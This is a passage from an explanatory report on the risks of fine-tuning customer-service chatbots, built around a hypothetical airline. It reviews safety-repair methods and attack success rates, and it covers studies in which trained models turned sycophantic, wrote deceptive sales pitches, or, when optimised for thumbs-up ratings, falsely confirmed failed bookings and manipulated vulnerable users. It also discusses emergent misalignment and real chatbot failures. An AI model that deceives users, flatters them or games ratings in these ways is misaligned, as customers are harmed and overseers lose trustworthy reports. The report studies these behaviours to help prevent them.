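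By this measure, more than a quarter of answers were still harmful after the repair, but the level depends heavily on the judge. A second judge rated only 80 of 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as harmful, or about 3 per cent, and 11 after repair. The first judge's figure for the same fine-tuned model was about 43 per cent, more than ten times as high. By both judges' ratings, SafeGene reduced harmful answers. The tests used single messages, so they don't show how the repaired models would handle a customer who keeps trying to get a harmful answer.

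### Two repairs without retraining

Two papers from November 2026 describe methods that need no further training. Both methods use the finding that a direction in a model's internal activity seems to control whether the model refuses a request, and they strengthen that direction in the tuned model's weights.

Chhabra and colleagues call their method SPECTRA. They find the direction by comparing the original aligned model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, and then change a weight matrix W in the tuned model as follows:

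$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

Here r is the refusal direction and α is the strength. Π is a projection, as in SafeLoRA, but it keeps the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. A layer that used to output h now outputs h + βr, where β = α r⊤Πh. The push towards refusal should therefore be strong when the layer's output resembles its output on harmful requests, and close to zero otherwise.

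The researchers applied this to the five medical, legal and finance models that had done badly on harmful requests from their own fields.

| Model | Harmful requests answered before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

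These are the best results of any repair on harmful requests from a company's own field, and SPECTRA needed no examples from that field. Scores on medical, legal and financial questions changed little. An automated attack that adds specially chosen text to a request still succeeded 43 per cent of the time against the repaired legal model, down from 66 per cent, and 47 per cent of the time against the repaired Llama finance model, down from 62 per cent. The researchers adjusted the settings for each model, so a company would probably have to tune them for its own model.

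Needless refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. This is an easy test because few of the instructions sound dangerous. It can't show whether the repaired bot would refuse a harmless question about kitchen knives.

Han and Takahashi (2026) measured that side effect more thoroughly in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They change the weights by λvv⊤W, where v is the safety direction and λ is the strength. SPECTRA's change has the same form, but with a projection Π that limits it to harmful-looking requests. Han and Takahashi compute v once from an aligned model. The adapter is a small file that can be added to any model tuned from that one, and a company can also remove it.

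They tested models that other people had tuned and published, using 15 sets of questions on harmful requests, cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. For eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the average safety score out of 100 was 50.9 before the repair and 59.3 after it, compared with 55.8 for the aligned model. At 59.3, about 41 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded, averaged over the tests. The 50.9 is a little misleading because one of the eight "tuned" models is the pretrained Llama, which scored lowest on safety. Without it, the average loss from fine-tuning is about 3 points instead of 5.

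When Han and Takahashi ran RESTA on the same eight models, the average score across all four kinds of test rose by 2.3 points, the same as with their own method. RESTA improved safety by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for their method, but it slightly reduced needless refusals, which their method increased. Their method made three of the eight models worse overall.

The trade-off was worse in versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The safety score rose by 5.6 points, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, so the overall average dropped slightly. This may be partly due to how the researchers computed the direction. In two small models where needless refusals had risen, they fell when the researchers replaced the harmless prompts used in the calculation with ordinary Alpaca instructions.

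All these scores are rough. Three automatic judges gave the same verdict on only 22.4 per cent of replies, and using a single judge could change the measured result from a gain in safety to a loss.

### What a company can use

A company that tunes a model through a provider cannot use most of these methods. It uploads a file and gets a model it can call, but the weights stay on the provider's machines.

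| Method | What it requires | Usable through a provider's fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mid-training | A pretrained model and control of all later training | No, but the developer can do it |
| Added refusals | Control of the training file | Yes |
| Gradient surgery | Control of the training program | No |
| RESTA, SafeLoRA, SafeMerge | The tuned weights and reference models | No |
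| SafeGene | The tuned weights, a matching add-on and some safety examples | No |
| SPECTRA, Safety Direction Adapter | The tuned weights and the original aligned model | No |

The provider could apply these repairs itself, or mix refusals into every customer's file. For models with locked weights, Seth and colleagues suggest steering and filters, but steering needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers who only send and receive text don't have. If Merrow tunes a model through a service, it can only add refusals to its file and put filters around the bot. In the one direct test of added refusals on a commercial model, the harmfulness rate stayed near 20 per cent, so Merrow would need a very good reason to launch the tuned version.

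A company that tunes an open model on its own machines has better options. It could add refusals during training and then try SafeMerge or SPECTRA, since either takes far less computing than another round of training. It should start with a weak repair and raise the strength in small steps, repeating its tests after each one. If no setting comes close to the aligned model's safety without making the bot worse at its job, the company can go back to the aligned model and put the tone it wanted into the system prompt.

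## Harms that come from what companies train their chatbots to do

Tests of whether a bot refuses harmful requests don't check its answers to ordinary questions, so fine-tuning could make Merrow's bot worse without changing any of the test results. Most customers ask only ordinary questions, such as whether a booking went through or whether the airline owes them money, and the bot may answer wrongly because its training favoured the wrong answer.

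The harms in this section come from what the company wanted the bot to do, or from the examples it chose. They are more direct than the weakened refusals that harmless training data can cause as a side effect, so the company has more power to prevent them.

### Training for warmth

People who contact an airline are often upset, so Merrow has good reason to want a kinder bot. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured the harm that training for warmth can do. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five aligned models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

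Each model answered the same questions before and after training: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. Warm training added 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, in medicine. (The paper's abstract speaks of rises of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

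The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the chatbot or a mistaken belief.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors after warm training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

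Sadness and mistaken beliefs often occur together in customer service. A man who missed a funeral because Merrow cancelled his flight may write that he thinks, mistakenly, that he has 90 days to claim a refund. On this evidence, a chatbot trained to be warm is more likely to agree with him.

The 2025 version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes some of the warm replies. When a user asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, the larger Llama's reply included the words "so glad you reached out" and confirmed that many such foods can contain it.

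Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral), and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on maths and general knowledge exams, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

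Merrow could fairly object that it wants a milder tone than the study used. The rewriting instructions asked for "extremely warm and genuinely caring messages", as if from the user's closest friend. A milder tone might reduce accuracy less, though the study doesn't show how much less. The researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies against the originals, so the training data may contain some factual errors. The models also answered from memory, whereas Merrow's bot would be given the refund rule.

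A company can put the tone into the system prompt instead of fine-tuning, but this doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In three of the models, a prompt with the same warm instructions reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training did. But when the user stated a mistaken belief, the drop reached 14 points for Qwen.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Merrow could write examples where the agent says she is sorry about the funeral, then explains in the next sentence that the fare isn't refundable and what the customer can claim instead. Nobody yet knows whether such examples would keep a model both warm and accurate.

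### Training for sales

Merrow would also like its bot to sell seat upgrades and travel insurance. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, using product descriptions from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who each chose the pitch they preferred and explained why. One training method used only the winning pitches, while the other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

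The researchers then had the simulated customers choose between the trained and original models' pitches for 1,024 new products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product description and flagged any misrepresentation.

| Model | Trained on | Contests won against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
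| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

For example, one pitch praised the soft silicone of a watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone and the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Even that small rise is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the share was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. Qwen became less truthful without selling noticeably more.

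The evidence is firmer from a second group of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. When Llama was trained on these customers' choices and comments, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, and the share was higher in every check after training than in any check before it. The other method produced only a small rise. Training for sales can make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends on the method and the audience.

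Companies can use simulated customers to find out which kinds of pitch the training favours without misleading anyone. Simulated customers can also predict what people will find appealing. In El and Zou's test, real people shown pairs of descriptions preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the simulated figure.

But those people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't pay for the watch case or find out what it was made of. Real customers also know things that aren't in the pitch, and may punish an invented claim. The simulation can't show how many would lose money, or whether returns and complaints would correct the model in the next round of training.

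Merrow could change what counts as a win by discarding any pitch with a claim that isn't on the product page before it looks at customers' preferences, and by counting a sale only if the customer still wants the insurance a month later. It shouldn't rely on the provider to reject harmful training data. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's service rejected their election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales.

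### Training on customers' ratings

A thumbs-up button gives Merrow free information about which replies customers like, but training on that information can go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in a setting very close to Merrow's in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds of simulated chats to favour replies that earned a thumbs up. In one scenario, the customer asks the bot to book a ticket, and the booking software returns an error that only the bot can see.

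Simulated customers tended to give bad ratings when the bot mentioned the booking error. During training, the bot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the customer out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of customers give a thumbs up when they hear that a booking has failed, and 90 per cent when they hear that it has gone through. A false confirmation then gets three times as many good ratings as the truth. The customer will later be stranded at the airport, but this doesn't affect the training because she gave her rating weeks before. If Merrow asked for the rating after the departure date, the false confirmation would nearly always be rated lower than the truth.

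The harm can also fall on a small group. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users likely to reward a bot that encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't change.

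Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent these harms, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the bot then learned to steer customers away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and no real customers took part. The simulation shows what training does when a bot can fool the people who rate it, but not how many real customers it could fool. This is a serious limitation for the therapy setting, but it matters less for bookings, because even a careful customer can't see an error that the software doesn't show her.

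A company can run into the same trouble without an elaborate training method if it fills its training file with five-star chats. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw similar results with a different training method. Merrow would do better to choose examples based on what the booking system recorded. It should include some in which the agent admits that a booking failed, even if the customer gave her one star for it.

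### Judgement about private information

A good support agent who sees a note about a passenger's medical condition while arranging a wheelchair won't mention it to the colleague who booked the trip. Researchers call this contextual privacy, meaning that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who would receive it and why.

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning affects a model's judgement about what private information to share. They used five datasets and six models, five from OpenAI plus Llama-3-8B. The main test has 493 scenarios in which an assistant has seen private material, such as a colleague's diagnosis in someone's notes, and has to decide what to pass on.

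The first experiment isolated one possible cause. The researchers created 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful replies. In one set of replies, the assistant used any information it could reach. In the other, it asked before using anything beyond the request. For example, when a user asked about his last appointment, the assistant in the first set gave the date and added some articles about his back pain. No reply in either set broke a confidence. But models trained on the first set lost 70.2 per cent of their privacy score on average, while those trained on the second lost less than 1.5 per cent.

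The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on existing datasets. Training on 3,000 real customer-support conversations from a collection called TweetSumm lowered the models' privacy scores by 17.1 and 18.9 per cent. These are relative falls, so a model that had handled 90 of 100 scenarios properly would now handle about 75 or 73. Training on school maths problems caused no measurable loss. Emotional conversations did slightly more damage than support chats, with falls of 24.3 and 20.4 per cent, so training a chatbot to be sympathetic, as Merrow might, could harm privacy as well as accuracy.

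This experiment is closer to Merrow's plan than any of the refusal experiments, because it used commercial models, the provider's own training service and real support chats. On a test of openly malicious tasks, scores changed by at most 2 per cent, and general ability held steady or improved. That is encouraging about refusals, but it also means that a bot that says too much could pass Merrow's usual tests and be launched.

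The privacy scenarios mostly concern personal assistants that read someone's emails and notes. A support bot that can access only the logged-in customer's bookings could reveal far less. Some risk remains because one booking can cover several travellers, and one of them may have told Merrow something the others don't know.

Companies can also improve the training data. Goel and colleagues scored each example by how far it pushed a model's internal activity away from responses that respect privacy. In the worst examples, users tended to disclose something personal and the assistant responded with sympathy. A long complaint about misdelivered parcels scored much worse than brisk troubleshooting of an Apple Watch. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3 to 14.9 per cent. Adding irrelevant demographic details about the user to the same conversations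 raised the loss to 33.3 per cent. Merrow should therefore remove any customer profile that the agent's reply doesn't need.

Merrow could instead put its sample replies in the prompt. When the researchers did this with up to 256 examples of the over-eager assistant, they found no significant loss of privacy.

### Customer records in the weights

A fine-tuned bot can also reveal a record it memorised during training, even when that record isn't in the conversation or the retrieved documents. Support staff often repeat a customer's details in their replies, and training on such replies makes the model more likely to write a customer's email address in a conversation that mentions her name.

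In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small medical and legal datasets of the kind a company might hold, with invented personal details. After fine-tuning, someone who knew a little about a person in the data had a better chance of recovering details such as an email address, a city or a date of birth. Their method relies on the probabilities a model gives to each token, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. They also trained all the weights, so their results may not carry over to LoRA. Still, chatbots in public use have revealed private details, as Lee Luda did in South Korea.

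Limiting what the bot can look up doesn't help here, because the same weights serve every customer. The remedy is to replace names, addresses and booking references with placeholders before training. Merrow loses little, since the booking system supplies the real details when the bot needs them. Placeholders also make it easier to erase a customer's data on request. Merrow can easily delete her record from the booking system, but removing it from a trained model may mean retraining without it.

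### Flawed examples that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow task badly could make it behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment and published a journal version of the paper in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with code that had security flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice.

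*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice, which is closer to what a support bot might learn. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones didn't. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

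The researchers looked for a cause in the model's internal activity and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. One interpretation is that training on bad advice makes a model more likely to write as the kind of character in its pretraining text who would give such advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models, including ones linked to deception and manipulation. The explanation is still incomplete, and according to Nature Asia's summary, it is unclear how the behaviour spreads.

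The effect is also uneven. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code causes it only in versions built for programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the training partly predicts which answers will become misaligned.

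Ordinary support transcripts differ from this data in ways that should protect Merrow. The experiments used thousands of examples that were wrong in the same way, whereas most of what Merrow's agents write is presumably right. When the training data mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the share of incorrect ones. Merrow's transcripts were also written by people, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

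Vetter and colleagues likewise found that human-written web documents about villains and domination didn't reliably cause the effect, but that synthetic questions and answers made from the same material did. This offers Merrow only limited reassurance, because its transcripts were written by people but also consist of questions and answers, and the study's summary doesn't show whether the authorship or the format matters.

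Some archives would be more worrying. Suppose Merrow had rewarded agents for keeping refunds low, and many had politely told customers with valid claims that they had none. Those replies would be subtly wrong, all in the same direction, and easy to mistake for good service. The same could happen if Merrow had a model write thousands of training answers from an outdated list of fare rules. None of these studies tested such data, so the risk is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

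Merrow should therefore check whether the replies in its file are true as well as polite. Reading thousands of them is slow, and researchers are trying to find the dangerous ones automatically. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can find them. The most influential examples differ between models, so a list made for one model may not suit another.

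Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict, before any training, which bad behaviours fine-tuning would make worse. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some of them harmless questions and answers, and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy. When simply asked which behaviours would get worse, leading models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51 per cent. Accuracy rose to 69.7 per cent with a system in which one model inspects the data and a formula combines its rating with results from earlier training runs.

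The researchers also used this system's signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of chat data. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but they showed little advantage in open conversation. A forecast like this might help Merrow decide which transcripts to read first, but it would be wrong too often to replace a test of the finished bot.

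If the bot goes wrong in this way, it may be easy to fix. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and fully suppressed the misalignment with 200 good examples. But Merrow would first have to notice the problem, and a test with only booking questions and forged passports might not reveal it. The OpenAI team used 44 questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world. No customer is likely to ask Merrow's bot that, but adding a few such questions to the test would take almost no effort.

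## What has gone wrong in chatbots used by customers and patients

Most of the evidence so far comes from test questions and simulated customers. Chatbots have also given false or harmful answers to real people, and some of those answers have led to court cases. Outsiders usually don't know how the company built the bot, so they can't tell what fine-tuning contributed. Two unusually well-documented cases involve a therapy chatbot from an American university and a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a student.

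### A therapy chatbot trained by experts

Therabot is a smartphone app that treats people by text chat, mostly with cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients change unhelpful habits and thoughts. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, and Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, began work on it at Dartmouth College in 2019.

The first versions failed badly, Jacobson told the podcast Depresh Mode (2025). The team first trained a model on posts from online forums where people support one another. When someone wrote that they were depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The team then trained a model on videos made for trainee therapists. That model mostly answered "Mm-hm", and after a few exchanges it blamed the user's mother, though nobody had mentioned her. Only about 1 in 10 of its replies were acceptable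 and suited to the person.

After that, the team wrote its own training data. Experts wrote both sides of imagined conversations, and a second expert checked each one. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on this. By about mid-2022, 9 in 10 replies met the team's standard. The team graded the replies itself, and the models may also have improved in the meantime, but the account fits the experiments well. In each case the model copied the kind of person in its training data, whether a depressed stranger or a therapist who mostly listens.

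Therabot's makers have given conflicting accounts of the underlying model. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the version they tested on patients used two open models, Falcon and Llama 2, which the team had fine-tuned on the experts' conversations. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that the team had trained its own model from scratch. Jacobson's account is more specific, so it seems best to treat Therabot as a fine-tuned model. Heinz may have meant that the training data were new, or he may have been referring to a later version. It isn't clear from either account whether the team started from the pretrained Llama 2 or the aligned chat version.

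*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, March 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

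After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent in users with depression and 31 per cent in those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19 per cent in the third group. These are changes from the start of the trial, and some people on a waiting list also improve, so the whole fall can't be attributed to Therabot. But all three groups improved significantly more than the people who were waiting.

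Staff read every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. These interventions mainly reflect how ill some of the users were. Staff also corrected Therabot's inappropriate replies 13 times, for instance when it gave medical advice.

Because staff read everything, their corrections give a rough error rate. About 101 people used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. If the bot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, or about one for every eight people given the app. If 100,000 people used Therabot in the same way and nobody read the messages, some 12,000 such replies would go uncorrected.

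The trial can't show how much of this safety came from fine-tuning, because it compared Therabot with no chatbot. A company needs to know how it compares with an untuned Llama 2 given a good system prompt. Jacobson told Hepburn that telling a general model to act as a therapist is probably the least effective way to get evidence-based replies, but the trial didn't test that.

Therabot also used separate models to estimate each user's risk of suicide, self-harm, violence and other dangers. When they detected a high risk, a red button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line began to flash, and the app alerted the staff. The trial is therefore good evidence that a fine-tuned chatbot can help patients under close supervision, but we can conclude little from it about fine-tuning alone.

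*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared two versions of a chatbot called Woebot, one that followed a script and one that added generative AI. Each of the 160 people in the trial used one version for two weeks. This design isolates one part of a system, and a trial of Llama 2 with and without the experts' conversations could do the same for Therabot.

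Fine-tuning did shape some of Therabot's behavior. If a user writes "I love you", the bot doesn't say it back. The experts' examples taught it to ask what makes the user feel that way, as a therapist might. It also keeps talking to a user in crisis, because Jacobson doesn't want to withhold what may be the only kind of help that person will accept. When a user holds a distorted belief, Therabot asks questions that lead the user to examine that belief. By contrast, the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were more likely to agree with a mistaken user. However, Therabot's published outcomes don't include a test of how often it agrees when it shouldn't.

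Users became attached to Therabot. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, and Heinz told Valley News that some seemed disappointed when the trial ended. Jacobson thinks people couldn't benefit without some attachment. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, worries that a therapist available 24 hours a day encourages dependence. Jacobson saw no sign of unhealthy use in the trial, but eight weeks is a short time to look for it.

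In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz couldn't say when or whether the public would get it. (Other apps with the same name are unrelated to Dartmouth.) When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision. Jacobson wants a larger trial first, and another that compares Therabot with human therapists.

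### A chatbot built from private messages

Lee Luda, also written Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female university student. Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and within a month it had more than 750,000 users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

Luda's replies soon caused an outcry. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that the bot told one user it "really hates" lesbians, used a racial slur for Black people, and made similar remarks about trans people. It also gave out names and home addresses. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021, 19 days after the launch. The company traced the abuse to the original training data and said the bot hadn't learned it from users, although DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes Luda as "effectively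 hijacked by users".

Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 users of Science of Love and a similar app. Science of Love analysed a couple's messages to judge how much one partner liked the other. The company did not remove or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages before using them for training.

Luda's model chose each reply from a database of about 100 million real messages that women in their twenties had sent, whereas a current chatbot writes its own replies. When Luda gave out an address, it had most likely picked a stored message that contained one. Deleting a message from the database would have stopped Luda from sending it, without retraining the model. Furukawa and Oprea studied a different danger, in which a model's weights hold the record.

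Luda is therefore weak evidence on whether task fine-tuning weakens refusals, since Scatter Lab didn't start from an aligned model that already refused some requests. The case does show a risk of training on archived conversations, which contain insults and private details that a bot can repeat. Merrow's booking chats are tamer than lovers' messages, but they include passport numbers and occasional messages from furious customers.

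Scatter Lab maintained that the messages in Luda's database no longer identified anyone. But it promised to discard both the database and the model once the investigations were over, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the data protection law. The violations Jo lists in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* include collecting data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, using details of people's sex lives without separate permission, and keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and left them there from October 2019 to January 2021. The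 messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

The regulator's central finding was about consent. Users of Science of Love had accepted terms that mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that nobody reading those words could have expected their messages to be used to build a chatbot. A company that plans to train on its support chats may be relying on a similar phrase in its own terms, perhaps one about improving its services. Other countries' laws differ, but what customers could have expected is likely to matter there too.

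Some of the users also sued. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay them between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). The court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised the data well enough and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, which lists the case as under appeal. Only people who sued can collect. If all 600,000 users received the minimum, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the regulator's penalty.

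### A scripted bot that gained a language model

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Researchers had scripted it with fixed replies based on a programme for preventing eating disorders, and a trial of that version had given good results. In May 2023, while the charity was closing its telephone helpline, a campaigner posted answers in which Tessa recommended cutting calories and weighing oneself regularly, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within days.

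Since the trial, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature that let the bot answer questions its script didn't cover. It isn't publicly known whether the model behind that feature was fine-tuned, so the case is not evidence for or against fine-tuning.

Jacobson, who built scripted chatbots for years before Therabot, told Hepburn that these frustrate users because the developer has to foresee every turn of the conversation, but that they never say anything the developer didn't intend. Tessa lost that protection once it could write its own answers, and the trial of the scripted version was no longer evidence that it was safe.

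### Policies that did not exist

Merrow's invented 90-day refund resembles a real case. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused his claim.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats this as confabulation, which it defines as a system filling a gap in its knowledge with something that sounds right. That may be what happened, but Air Canada gave the tribunal that heard the case no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out. The reply could have come from a language model or from a scripted bot for which an employee had written the wrong answer, so the case, though important in law, is not evidence about fine-tuning.

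A language model was more clearly at fault at Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. In April 2025 some users found that switching computers logged them out. The company's support bot, which signed its emails "Sam", replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and some customers said they were cancelling before the company corrected the mistake. Anysphere apologised, blamed the logouts on a technical fault, and promised to label replies written by AI. It didn't say in its apology how it had built or trained the bot.

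New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers about the law. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, using Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that the bot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in New York. The city added stronger warnings but kept the bot online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he planned to end it to save money. The city hasn't said publicly whether the bot was fine-tuned.

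If a Reddit post retold in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* is true, a customer of a small British business spent an hour in February 2026 persuading its chatbot to offer larger and larger discounts, until it produced a code for 80 per cent off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The bot had no power to create real codes, so the shop's ordinary checkout software rejected this one, which limited the damage. The customer instead paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments, and the owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. How the bot was trained is unknown.

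Fine-tuning could in principle prevent some of these errors. A bot trained to say when it can't answer, like Kasisto's bank model, might have told Cursor's users that it couldn't explain the logouts. That training might not have helped in New York, where the relevant rules were available and the bot still got them wrong.

### Why reports cannot give a rate

News reports can't be used to calculate how often chatbots give harmful answers, because they describe only a few of those answers and don't include the total number of answers given. They also miss every error that nobody notices. Moffatt learned that the bot was wrong because he asked Air Canada for money and it refused. If a bot wrongly tells a passenger that he has no claim, he may give up without discovering the error.

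The number of public complaints depends on three things:

$$\text{complaints} = \text{chats} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors reported}$$

Suppose one bot handles a million chats and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong, and one error in 100 leads to a complaint. That makes 10 complaints. A second bot handles 100,000 chats and gets 2 per cent wrong, but only one error in 200 leads to a complaint. It also receives 10 complaints, although it is wrong 20 times as often.

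*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) tracked user reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, and found that complaints of sexual harassment peaked at 2.97 per cent of reviews. That figure covers only people who wrote reviews, many of whom had a reason to, so the share of conversations involving harassment could be far lower or higher. The trend is more informative. Complaints rose as the company moved to more capable models with fewer scripted replies, and fell after it restricted sexual features. But the company changed several things over those years, so the timing alone can't show that a new model was to blame.

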